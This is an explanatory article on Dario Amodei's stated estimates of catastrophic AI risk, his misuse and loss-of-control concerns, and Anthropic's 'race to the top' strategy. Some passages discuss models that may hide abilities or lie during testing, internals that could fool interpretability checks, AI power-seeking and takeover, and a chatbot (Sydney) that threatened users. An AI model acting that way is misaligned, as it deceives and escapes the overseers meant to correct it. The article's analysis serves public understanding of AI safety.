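# Dario Amodei's public estimates of catastrophic AI risk and the "race to the top"

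## Who Dario Amodei is and which dangers he describes

Dario Amodei is an AI researcher and the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic builds frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Amodei has warned since 2023 that such models could cause a catastrophe, and he has given a rough percentage for the chance. His main argument for building them anyway is that a careful company at the forefront can pull its rivals towards safer practice, a strategy he calls the "race to the top". In 2023 he talked mostly about the dangers of biological weapons and of AI that its makers cannot control. By 2026 he had added dictatorship, mass unemployment and the loss of human purpose.

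### From speech recognition to Anthropic

In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei said he took a degree in physics, did graduate work in biophysics and moved into AI at the end of 2014, when he joined Andrew Ng's group at the Chinese company Baidu. His task was to build the best speech recogniser he could. He knew little about the field, so he tried obvious changes, such as adding layers to the network or training it for longer on more data, and the recogniser kept improving. At first he assumed this was peculiar to speech recognition, but over the next few years he saw the same pattern in game-playing and robotics. After seeing the first GPT language model in 2017, he became convinced that language was the best area for scaling up models, because there is so much text to learn from.

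In 2016, while at Google, Amodei led the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which treated AI accidents as practical research problems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase or covering up a mess instead of cleaning it. He then worked at OpenAI on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT, and left at the end of 2020. According to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he left because he wanted to build a more trusted model, and he founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI staff.

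The idea he took with him is the scaling hypothesis, which holds that a network becomes steadily more capable when it gets more computation, data and parameters together, with little need for clever new methods. He compares this to a chemical reaction, which stops if any one ingredient runs out. Researchers measure the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. In August 2023, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* that people can sometimes forecast the loss to several significant figures, though nobody has a satisfying explanation of why it falls so smoothly. Particular abilities are much harder to forecast. A model's chance of getting a sum right may rise from one in a million to one in a thousand while the model still looks unable to add, and then quite suddenly it can.

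If the hypothesis holds, great benefit and great danger come from the same source. In biology, for example, progress depends on knowing and connecting many facts, which suits a large language model, and knowledge that helps with a cure can also help with a weapon. Scaling also doesn't give a model values, because learning to predict the next word doesn't settle what goals it should have. So Amodei does not expect alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, to come automatically as models grow. If nobody can forecast when a given ability will appear, the same is true of dangerous abilities.

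### The interviews of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amodei sorted AI risks into short-term, medium-term and long-term ones (Oreskovic, 2023). A few weeks later, he and Patel discussed two of the more serious risks at length: misuse, in which people use AI to do great harm, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can correct or stop them.

Amodei thought alignment was more like juggling, which people do badly until they have practised. He disagreed with the usual view of it as a single theorem, like the (then unproved) Riemann hypothesis, that somebody will either prove or fail to prove. Two facts worried him. If a sufficiently powerful model wanted to destroy humanity, people would have basically no way to stop it. Developers are also bad at controlling the models they already have, as Microsoft had found when its Bing chatbot, under the name Sydney,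 threatened people and behaved obsessively. A developer might get a model like Sydney or one like Claude, depending on details that nobody fully understands. When Patel asked him for probabilities that alignment is easy, hard or beyond present civilisation, he declined, and said all three deserved serious consideration.

Amodei wanted a way to check whether alignment training had worked. He said current training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place and only teaches the model not to express it, and that nobody knows what the training changes inside. Interpretability research tries to read what a model is computing from its internal workings, and Amodei likened it to an X-ray. He compared alignment methods to a training set and interpretability to a test set. Developers would train the model to behave, then look inside to judge whether it would still behave in situations they never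 tried. They would look for broad features, such as plans that differ from its stated intentions.

The scheme works only if developers never train a model to look good on the X-ray, because the X-ray would then stop being evidence. It also assumes that the model's internals are not arranged to fool the people looking. Amodei thought this assumption was reasonable for models just above human level, but that somebody should verify it. He also said the method was not yet anywhere near up to the task. If the X-rays showed problems moving around inside a model instead of disappearing, he would take that as a sign that alignment is very difficult.

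Amodei gave a timeframe for one danger, biological misuse. He had just told the US Senate that AI might enable large-scale biological attacks within two to three years. He based this on about six months of work in which Anthropic and specialists studied every stage of an attack. Anyone can look up some of the steps, but others require knowledge that is scattered across textbooks or learned only through laboratory work. The models of 2023 could supply that knowledge only occasionally, but the trend from older models to newer ones pointed to a real problem. Patel reminded him that he had co-written OpenAI's post about withholding GPT-2 over fears of misuse that later looked laughable. Amodei answered that the post had made its uncertainty clear and that his new forecast was also uncertain, perhaps fifty-fifty.

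Amodei expected misuse to come first and loss of control perhaps soon after, and he considered neither less serious than the other. If a model could take over the world on its own, a small group that controlled it could use it to do the same, so any successful plan has to address both dangers.

When he spoke to Fridman fifteen months later, he quickly set present-day harms aside to talk about what could happen "on the grandest scale". His examples of catastrophic misuse now included cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biology. He argued that few people are both highly skilled and intent on mass killing, since skilled people usually have careers and reputations to lose, and that AI could end the protection this gives everyone else by giving anyone the skill.

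The risk of losing control, which he now called "autonomy risks", grows as people give models longer tasks with less supervision, such as handling a whole codebase or, someday, a company. He sounded fairly hopeful about it, comparing the work to making aircraft safe and saying he saw no major missing piece. But he also expected that more capable models might hide their abilities or lie when tested. In that case, developers will need evidence other than what a model says, such as the X-ray of its internals.

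Fridman opened the episode with a clip in which Amodei says he is optimistic about meaning in a world with AI and worries more about economics and the concentration of power. He is comparing these worries only with meaning, and elsewhere in the interview he calls preventing catastrophic misuse the "number one" priority. Still, power had become a more prominent concern since his 2023 interview with Patel, in which he raised the balance of power between countries as one of several problems that any good outcome must solve.

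### "The Adolescence of Technology"

Amodei published his main essay on risk, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), on 26 January 2026. It is 20,000 words long, according to Fortune (2026). He first defines "powerful AI" as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security official should fear if such a country, with a population of 50 million, appeared around 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprints much of Amodei's answer and argues with it in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

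The official's first question is whether the country is hostile. This is loss of control again, and Amodei adds that good AIs may not keep bad ones in check, because companies use similar training methods, perhaps on very few underlying models, and the methods may fail everywhere at once. His first remedy is training. Anthropic gives Claude a "constitution", a document of principles and values rather than a long list of rules, and he thinks it feasible within 2026 to train Claude so that it almost never goes against the document's spirit. He would use interpretability to check the result, much as he described in 2023. He also wants companies to monitor their models in use and publish the problems they find. Because he expects commercial pressure to work against all of these measures, he wants legislation, starting with transparency laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

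Amodei's concern about misuse for destruction is still mainly about biology. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has run a filter on Claude that detects and blocks output related to bioweapons, because its tests then showed the models getting close to the level where they might pose a risk. That was two years after his Senate testimony, so by the company's own measurements his forecast was about right. Amodei fears that rivals will drop such filters to save money. He proposes transparency rules first, then narrower laws once it is clearer at what point models become dangerous. He also wants better physical defences, including early detection of outbreaks, air purification and faster vaccines. The essay cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 gene synthesis providers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu. He concedes one good objection, that the disturbed people who might want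 to kill on a large scale are unpredictable and may never use what AI offers them.

Amodei now treats seizing power, the worry from the Fridman clip, as a separate class of risk. Autocracies have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but autonomous weapons and AI surveillance would remove that limit. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he fears, democracies with strong AI second, and AI companies fourth. He would refuse to sell China chips or the machines that make them. He would supply AI to democratic governments for defence but forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. He also wants an international taboo on the worst abuses, and close scrutiny of AI companies and their ties to government. A reader may wonder whether the head of an AI company is the right person to rank AI companies fourth,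 and thezvi calls the placing "curious".

Economic disruption is the other large addition. Amodei expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he worries that wealth, and therefore political influence, will become concentrated in a few hands. He proposes better data on job losses, careful adoption of AI by companies, large-scale giving by the rich (Anthropic's founders have pledged 80 percent of their wealth) and eventually government intervention. He describes these measures as ways to gain time.

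The last class, indirect effects, covers problems that might arise even if everything else goes well: biology advancing too fast to absorb, unhealthy ways of living with AI, and people lacking a purpose. It is the only class without a section on defences in the outline posted by habryka (2026) in *Dario Amodei* on the forum LessWrong.

Amodei rejects both "doomerism" and complacency about AI risk. He uses "doomerism" to mean the belief that disaster is inevitable, which he thinks is both false and self-fulfilling, and more loosely any quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He grants that many people have thought soberly about the subject for years, but says that in 2023 and 2024 the most sensational voices became prominent and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In his view, this made a backlash certain and turned AI risk into a partisan issue. Yet he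 finds it absurd to be unconcerned about a country of geniuses, and he notes that the political mood shifted towards AI's opportunities just as the real danger came closer. He therefore prefers limited rules now and stronger ones if the evidence becomes stronger. In January he also thought it untenable to stop AI or even slow it substantially, because the recipe is simple and authoritarian countries would continue, but by September he was calling for slower progress.

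### Would a misaligned AI seek power?

Pessimists have long argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, so a capable AI will tend to seek power whatever its goal is. In the essay, Amodei calls this a vague conceptual argument that people mistake for proof. He writes that it assumes an AI pursues one narrow goal single-mindedly, whereas the models Anthropic studies are psychologically far messier. His treatment of the pessimists drew sharp replies.

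Thezvi calls this a straw man and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of the pessimists, who argues that the number of goals makes no difference. Power is as useful to an AI that wants paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, as it is to one that wants only paperclips. On this view, the messiness of present models isn't very reassuring either, because it is a way of coping with limited ability and should fade as models become more capable.

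This answers Amodei's objection to the "narrow goal", since Yudkowsky is right that the argument doesn't depend on one. But Amodei also objected to the picture of an AI that picks whatever action best serves its goals, and the best reply on his behalf builds on this second objection. An AI can have an incentive to seize power without being motivated to do so. A programming system might be able to work out that seizing the world's computers would improve its chance of finishing the program, and still spend all its effort on the code, because training has shaped it to think about code. Many capable people also pass up power that would help them achieve their goals.

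The reply seems sound for models like the present ones. Whether it holds for later models depends on how developers train them, and Amodei's own forecast gives reason to doubt that it will. In a passage that Glenn Lockwood excerpts, he writes that AI may be only one or two years from building its successors autonomously. People would then have much less influence over how those models are shaped. But Amodei does not need the reply to succeed completely, because he accepts a weaker form of the worry. He thinks systems that are intelligent, agentic, coherent and hard to control are dangerous, even if nobody can say exactly how things would go wrong.

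### How soon, and how sure

The time available to work on these problems depends on when powerful AI arrives. In the essay, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei says that if progress continues at its present pace, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. Shortly afterwards, Dwarkesh Patel asked him for numbers in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90 percent. He split the remaining 10 percent roughly evenly between shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and doubt about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Later in the conversation, he gave the ten-year figure as "99%, 95%". For one to three years, he had only a hunch of about fifty-fifty.

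These are all estimates of when a capability will exist. Someone could accept all of them and still think catastrophe is very unlikely or nearly certain.

Patel asked why, if Amodei believed this, Anthropic was not buying every computer it could get. Amodei answered that revenue might trail the technology by a year or two, or conceivably five, and that a company goes bankrupt if it orders computing power for tenfold yearly growth and grows only fivefold. So although he is close to certain about the decade, he does not risk the company on a prediction of the exact year.

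## The probabilities he has stated and what they cover

A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. The term began as shorthand on LessWrong, where a commenter used it as early as 2009, and it became common in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. People mean different things by doom. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and humanity's loss of control over society. People may also have different periods in mind, and some assume that somebody will build very powerful AI while others allow for the chance that nobody does. Amodei says he hates the term, but he has still given estimates.

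### The figures on record

Amodei gave the earliest traceable figure at a Fortune conference in Utah, which Oreskovic reported in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (2023). His better-known range of 10 to 25 percent dates from autumn 2023. The host of Newcomer's podcast quoted it in the 17 October episode, *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023), without naming the interview it came from. That interview was almost certainly The Logan Bartlett Show's *EP 82* (2023), which came out eleven days earlier and has a chapter called "Probability of AI Catastrophe". Axios' *Amodei on AI* reported the 25 percent figure he gave in September 2025, and Emily Chang of Bloomberg brought up the 10 to 25 percent range again in her film *Inside Anthropic* (2026).

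| Date and occasion | Question | His words | Outcome covered | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2023, Fortune conference | Is he an optimist or a pessimist about AI? | "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" | AI going "wrong", with no definition | None |
| 6 October 2023, Logan Bartlett's podcast | The probability of an AI catastrophe | 10 to 25 percent that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | Catastrophe for civilisation | None in the quotation |
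| 17 September 2025, Axios summit in Washington | What is his p(doom)? | "25% chance that things go really, really badly" and "75% chance that things go really, really well" | Things going "badly", with no definition | None |
| 30 April 2026, Bloomberg interview (film released 10 June) | Could something Anthropic built cause the civilisational collapse to which he gives 10 to 25 percent? | "25% is too high" | Civilisational collapse, in Chang's phrase | None |

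The Bloomberg interview may not belong in the table, because the number came from Chang, though Amodei didn't dispute it. He attributed the probability to how simple the recipe for the technology is and how many countries and companies could follow it. Chang then pointed out that nobody would board a plane with a 25 percent chance of crashing. Amodei agreed that 25 percent was too high, evidently meaning that the risk was unacceptable rather than that the estimate was exaggerated, and said Anthropic was trying to make the probability much lower.

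A summary of the longer cut, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), describes him as "reaffirming" the range. The time stamp is shortly after a question about the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Chang's question comes at the same point in the film, so this is probably the same exchange.

Amodei appears to have given no percentage since then. When he called for slower progress in September 2026, he warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*). He gave no probability for that warning, though it has a definite outcome and a date, which his percentages lack. His long essay of January 2026 was no more exact. In a passage thezvi quotes, he wrote that he did not intend to communicate "certainty or even likelihood".

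In a July 2025 interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, Amodei also gave "20 or 25%" as the chance that AI progress would stall, which is separate from his similar figures for catastrophic risk.

The 25 percent Amodei gave in 2025 is the top of the range he gave in 2023, and Axios noted in 2025 that he had used the number before. The table is therefore not evidence of a rising trend.

### What counts as "really, really badly"

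The outcomes in the table differ. A permanent dictatorship would be a catastrophe for civilisation but not a collapse, and a civilisation could collapse without everybody dying. "This will go wrong" might cover something milder than either.

News outlets interpreted Amodei's 25 percent estimate differently. Axios defined p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, which would make his figure an estimate of extinction risk. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described the outcome as a "society-ending disaster". Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* connected the figure with job losses and national security risks. The phrase "really, really badly" fits all of these. A reading broader than extinction seems more natural, because Amodei had been talking about the future of work in the same conversation and regularly names several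 kinds of danger. He doesn't seem to have given a separate figure for extinction.

An invented example shows why nobody can work one out from the total. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10 percent chance that people lose control of AI, a 10 percent chance of catastrophic misuse and a 7 percent chance of an AI-backed dictatorship, and treats these dangers as independent. The chance of escaping all of them is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.93, or about 0.753. The chance that at least one happens is therefore

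1 − 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.93 ≈ 0.247,

or about 25 percent. None of the three starting numbers is Amodei's. If loss of control would kill everyone half the time, and the other dangers never would, this person's estimate of extinction is only 5 percent. Somebody else could arrive at the same total by thinking about extinction alone.

The total also depends on how the dangers are related. If no two could happen together, it would be their sum, 27 percent. If misuse and dictatorship happened only after people had lost control, it would be 10 percent. Amodei thinks misuse and loss of control are connected, so even with his separate estimates, a reader couldn't calculate the total by treating the dangers as independent.

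Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, published a breakdown of his views in 2023. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50 percent, but the chance of an AI takeover at about 20 percent. Someone who heard only the larger number would overestimate how likely he thought a takeover was.

The 25 and 75 percent in Amodei's Axios answer add up to 100, which leaves no room for a middling outcome, yet he describes one himself. In *Inside Anthropic* he said that very fast economic growth could come together with high unemployment and high inequality, which is hard to call either really, really good or really, really bad. He was probably rounding off an answer on stage, and some of the probability likely belongs in between, though he may think AI is powerful enough to push the world to one extreme or the other.

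### What kind of number this is

Amodei doesn't seem to have published any model or calculation behind these figures, which are personal judgements. There are no past cases of civilisations building powerful AI from which to estimate the risk, and Scribner notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess".

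Amodei's 2023 forecast about biological weapons was better founded, and it had a date by which people could check it. Nobody can check a 25 percent chance of catastrophe with no date, because the estimate is consistent both with a catastrophe happening and with none having happened yet.

Even as a guess, Amodei's estimate separates him from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", and from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist who puts it at 99.99 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains that, inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Amodei's number is probably best read the same way. He expects things to go well, and he thinks disaster is likely enough that preventing it should be a large part of his company's work.

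Amodei's estimate has hardly changed. Between 2023 and 2026, AI systems improved enormously and researchers learned a good deal about how they fail, yet the range he accepted from Chang was the one he had given in 2023. The good and bad news may have cancelled out, but his estimate looks more like a settled attitude than something he recalculates as evidence comes in.

### Are the odds fixed?

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, that the size of the risk from AI depends on what people do. He considers it fundamentally wrong to imagine building AI, as people have, as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. Whether somebody can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards, and the risk of losing control of it depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it,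 and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

This is a good objection to treating the odds as fixed. But a forecast can allow for how people are likely to act. A forecast of next year's road deaths already includes a guess about how many people will drive drunk, and nobody concludes from the forecast that drunk driving makes no difference. In the same way, an estimate of AI risk can be an average over what developers and governments might do:

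P(disaster) = P(careful) × P(disaster if careful) + P(careless) × P(disaster if careless).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the world is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that the risk is 5 percent if it is careful and 45 percent if it is careless. The average, 25 percent, is an honest forecast, even though people can cut the risk to 5 percent by being careful. So the objection refutes the idea that the odds are fixed, but not the forecast. Amodei seems to have thought of his own number this way in the spring, when he told Chang that Anthropic was trying to lower it.

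The essay may imply a gloomier view than its tone suggests. Amodei writes of the risks that with the right choices "we can make them very small". If he is right and still puts the overall risk at about 25 percent, almost all of that risk must come from cases in which people make the wrong choices. He must then think the chance of wrong choices is at least roughly 25 percent, and higher if they don't always end in disaster. If he puts the overall risk at 10 percent, the minimum is about 10 percent.

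Amodei told Chang that the probability comes from the existence of many countries and many companies, and no single company controls those. People who neither build nor regulate AI can do little to change the odds.

The most useful numbers would be the separate estimates behind the average, such as the risk with Anthropic in the race and the risk without it. According to the summary of the longer Bloomberg interview, Amodei argued that the company's actions lower the probability more than they raise it, but he doesn't appear to have said by how much.

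### Coxon, Hubinger and a mass audience

For years, mainly researchers and the reporters who covered them discussed this kind of estimate. That changed on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years at OpenAI and several months at Anthropic. In a post on X, he accused the frontier companies of "gambling with our lives". The post was viewed more than 110 million times within days, according to Axios.

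The alarm grew when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, putting the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) under human control. The following Sunday, Coxon appeared on NBC's *Meet the Press*. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for other senators.

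Definitions tended to drop out as the numbers spread. The software developer Armin Ronacher is a candid example. Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, describes reading about the employee with the 10 percent estimate, looking up other people's estimates, and finding that Amodei's "probability of something bad happening" seemed to be 10 to 25 percent. Human extinction within ten years and "something bad" at any time had become two entries on one scale. (Ronacher himself doubts that AI will cause an extinction and worries more about what it does to people.)

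Of the two Anthropic men, Hubinger may well be the more pessimistic, even though his figure is 10 percent and Amodei's is 25. Hubinger's figure covers only extinction by 2036, while Axios asked Amodei about the chance of things going really, really badly. That outcome includes extinction, so Hubinger's answer to the Axios question could not be lower than 10 percent and would probably be a good deal higher.

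Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent is also for extinction, but Axios reports it without a time limit. In 2024 Hinton said that his own impression was above 50 percent, and that 10 to 20 percent was his view after considering everything, including what other people thought. When experts adjust their estimates towards one another's like this, similar numbers are weaker evidence than if each expert had reached them independently.

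Surveys are clearer about what they measure, though their numbers are still guesses. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the average estimate for human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power within 100 years was 14.4 percent. The median was only 5 percent, so a minority with very high estimates pulled up the average. Scribner charts a more recent survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, which asked experts how likely catastrophic harm was between 2025 and 2030 if companies continue as they are. They gave 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities and 21 percent for cyberattacks and weapons. Unlike Amodei's estimates, these specify the danger, the period and an assumption about how companies behave.

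### Marketing or recklessness?

Some critics call such figures fear marketing. Tangermann argues in *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human* that AI leaders gain from frightening investors, because a technology that could devastate humanity must be immensely powerful, and the companies can then sell themselves as the remedy. Many people also read Hubinger's post as marketing, since it appeared weeks before a stock-market flotation that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, while others called the post a blunder.

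When Chang raised "doom marketing" in connection with Amodei's warnings about jobs, Amodei replied that the accusation "is itself cheap marketing", which does little to answer it. Better evidence against the charge comes from people who had little to gain. Coxon gave up stock options when he left, according to Winnerman's *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* (2026), and Hinton has no AI company of his own to promote. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic listed the end of humanity among the risk factors for its flotation, but companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so this is weak evidence of what its leaders believe.

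Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, calls Amodei's January essay partly a marketing message but not an insincere one. The same seems roughly true of Amodei's percentages. His commercial motive is a reason not to rely on his number alone, but it doesn't show that the number is too high.

Other critics take the number at face value and ask why anyone is building the product. Winnerman writes that nobody would allow a car on the road at such odds. Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't yet know how to make it safe. Most of the doubts about what the figures mean don't weaken this objection. Even if Amodei's true estimate of extinction were 1 percent, the risk would far exceed any that people accept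 from aircraft or medicines.

Amodei told Chang that an airline could be ten times safer than its rivals and still be unable to guarantee that its planes would never crash. The comparison doesn't help him much, because the complaint is about the size of the risk rather than the lack of a guarantee. A tenth of 25 percent is 2.5 percent, which would still be an unacceptable chance of a crash. Passengers also choose to fly, whereas most of the people exposed to the risk from AI did not choose it. Amodei's real defence is that other companies will build the technology whether or not Anthropic does, and it works only if Anthropic makes the whole industry safer than it would otherwise be.

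## How the race to the top is meant to work, and whether it has

Amodei's defence of building a technology he considers so dangerous has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Other companies and countries will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. The size of the risk depends on how they build it.
3. A careful company can change how its rivals build.
4. So the world runs less risk with such a company in it than without one.

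The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a company that makes its rivals more careful may also make them faster. The argument needs a further premise, that the added care outweighs the added speed. The first premise is also weaker than it sounds, since every company in the race can cite the others to justify taking part, and each new entrant makes the premise more true.

### How the idea developed

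Anthropic had the idea of a race to the top before it used that name. In its March 2023 statement "Core Views on AI Safety", Anthropic gave its motto as "show, don't tell" and said it had concentrated on releasing safety research of value to the whole field. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the statement, Matuschak found it unpersuasive because it didn't explain why other labs would take notice of published safety work, or how Anthropic's founders, funders and staff would resist their own incentives to go faster.

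In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties safeguards to the capabilities of its models. The original policy committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Under such a rule, a company can't sell its next model until it has solved the outstanding safety problems, so wanting to sell the model gives it a reason to do safety work. Anthropic hoped that other frontier companies would adopt similar rules, creating a "race to the top".

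When Amodei explained the phrase to Fridman in November 2024, he talked more about reputation. He argued that no company wants to look irresponsible, so if Anthropic does something visibly responsible, others will tend to copy it. Anthropic then loses an advantage and has to find another. He said the point was not for one company to be the good guy, and that he would welcome rivals joining in.

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic is supposed to demonstrate that a company can behave responsibly, and that "market-like forces" should then push its rivals to do the same. He denies that the strategy is a sprint to finish safe AI before somebody else finishes the unsafe kind. A company that only wanted to finish first would be glad to see its rivals fall behind, but Amodei's strategy succeeds only if they copy Anthropic.

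### Four ways to pull a rival along

The simplest way for safety methods to spread is publication. Anthropic develops a method, tries it on its own models and describes it openly, and a rival can then use it without paying for the research. This should work well for methods that are cheap or improve the product, but badly for those that lose customers, which may include Anthropic's filter for biological weapons. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, reports Amodei saying that the safeguards are strict enough for biologists to joke about, and that rivals sometimes use this in their sales pitches.

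Amodei describes recruitment in more detail. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice. When these candidates accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. This is plausible, because frontier companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, but the evidence is Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may cite the practice because they have to fit Anthropic's culture, which could lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

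Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect, according to Amodei. For instance, a bank might ask its other AI suppliers why they don't publish the tests that Anthropic publishes. But customers can also discourage safety measures, as the biological filter shows.

Public reporting of risks works more slowly. Anthropic publishes detailed analyses of what its models might do, the public and legislators learn what to ask for, and governments can then require it of all developers. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. This may be the most dependable channel, because a practice required by law no longer depends on a rival's goodwill, though by then it spreads more through politics than through imitation.

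### Two test cases

Amodei's favourite example is interpretability. He told Fridman that Anthropic worked on it for years with no commercial use in sight, that the work attracted recruits, and that interpretability teams then appeared at other companies. But Chris Olah, the co-founder who leads this work at Anthropic, had already studied the insides of neural networks at Google and then at OpenAI. His OpenAI team published "Zoom In", an influential paper on the subject, in March 2020, before Anthropic existed, so Anthropic can't have introduced its rivals to the field.

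But rivals did take up one particular method. In October 2023 Anthropic published "Towards Monosemanticity", which used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that separates a model's jumbled internal activity into features that people can often recognise, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. Another group had published much the same method a few weeks earlier, so Anthropic deserves only part of the credit. Google DeepMind published an improved version in April 2024, and OpenAI applied the method to GPT-4 that June. Both companies' papers cite Anthropic's work, so there is a record of rivals imitating what Anthropic published. Amodei's word is the only evidence that recruits prompted them to do so, or that they were afraid of looking irresponsible.

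The RSP is a clearer case. Anthropic published it on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. All three policies name dangerous capabilities, provide for testing models for them, and tie safeguards to the results. OpenAI's first version also barred the company from releasing a model that still scored above "medium" risk after safeguards, and from continuing to develop one that scored above "high".

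The resemblance is documented, but its cause is less certain. The British government was asking companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and ARC Evals (now METR), an evaluation group that had helped Anthropic with the RSP, was promoting the idea to the whole industry. Anthropic probably led other companies to adopt such policies sooner by showing that a company could operate under one, but they might well have adopted them anyway.

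Companies can also follow one another in lowering safety standards. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a third version of the RSP, which dropped the commitment to stop unilaterally. A LessWrong post, *anthropic has solved alignment*, argues for the change, perhaps ironically, on the grounds that rivals never made similar commitments, so the pause put Anthropic at a disadvantage without getting anyone to coordinate. That overlooks OpenAI's stopping rule, but no common rule for the industry had emerged. The change also weakened the incentive that "race to the top" described in 2023, because a company with no obligation to stop can sell its next model without solving the safety problem first.

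The revised policy relies more on public goals with dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one, due by 1 January 2027, to find ways around the company's chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic reported reaching the goal on 6 October 2026 with an automated system. Goals like this let outsiders check whether the company does what it said it would, but Anthropic chooses them itself, and they are no substitute for a promise to stop.

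### The cost of being in front

Amodei concedes that the strategy has "a real tension". A leading company has more influence over other companies' safety practices, but being ahead also accelerates the field. Rivals see from its results what is possible and spend more to catch up, which leaves everyone less time for safety work.

Some invented numbers show what the strategy has to achieve. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 25 percent without the company, that imitation of its safety practices removes 5 percentage points, and that the acceleration it causes adds *a* points. Then

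risk with the company = 25 − 5 + *a*.

The company does net good only if *a* is less than 5. If acceleration adds 2 points, the risk falls to 22 percent. If it adds 7, the risk rises to 27 percent, even though rivals become equally careful in both cases.

Moving into the lead changes both effects. Suppose the company removes 5 points of risk and adds 3 when it is in second place, and removes 8 and adds 9 when it is in first. Its pull is stronger from the lead, as Amodei says, but the total risk is 26 percent, compared with 23 percent from second place. Taking the lead therefore lowers the total risk only if the extra pull is larger than the extra acceleration.

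Nobody seems to have measured either effect. Amodei cites Anthropic's record as evidence that the strategy is worthwhile, particularly the revenue and the parts of its lead that he says it has given up for safety.

### The exchange with Nathan Calvin

Critics attacked that record in October 2026, after the press obtained a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had written. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised changes. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive.

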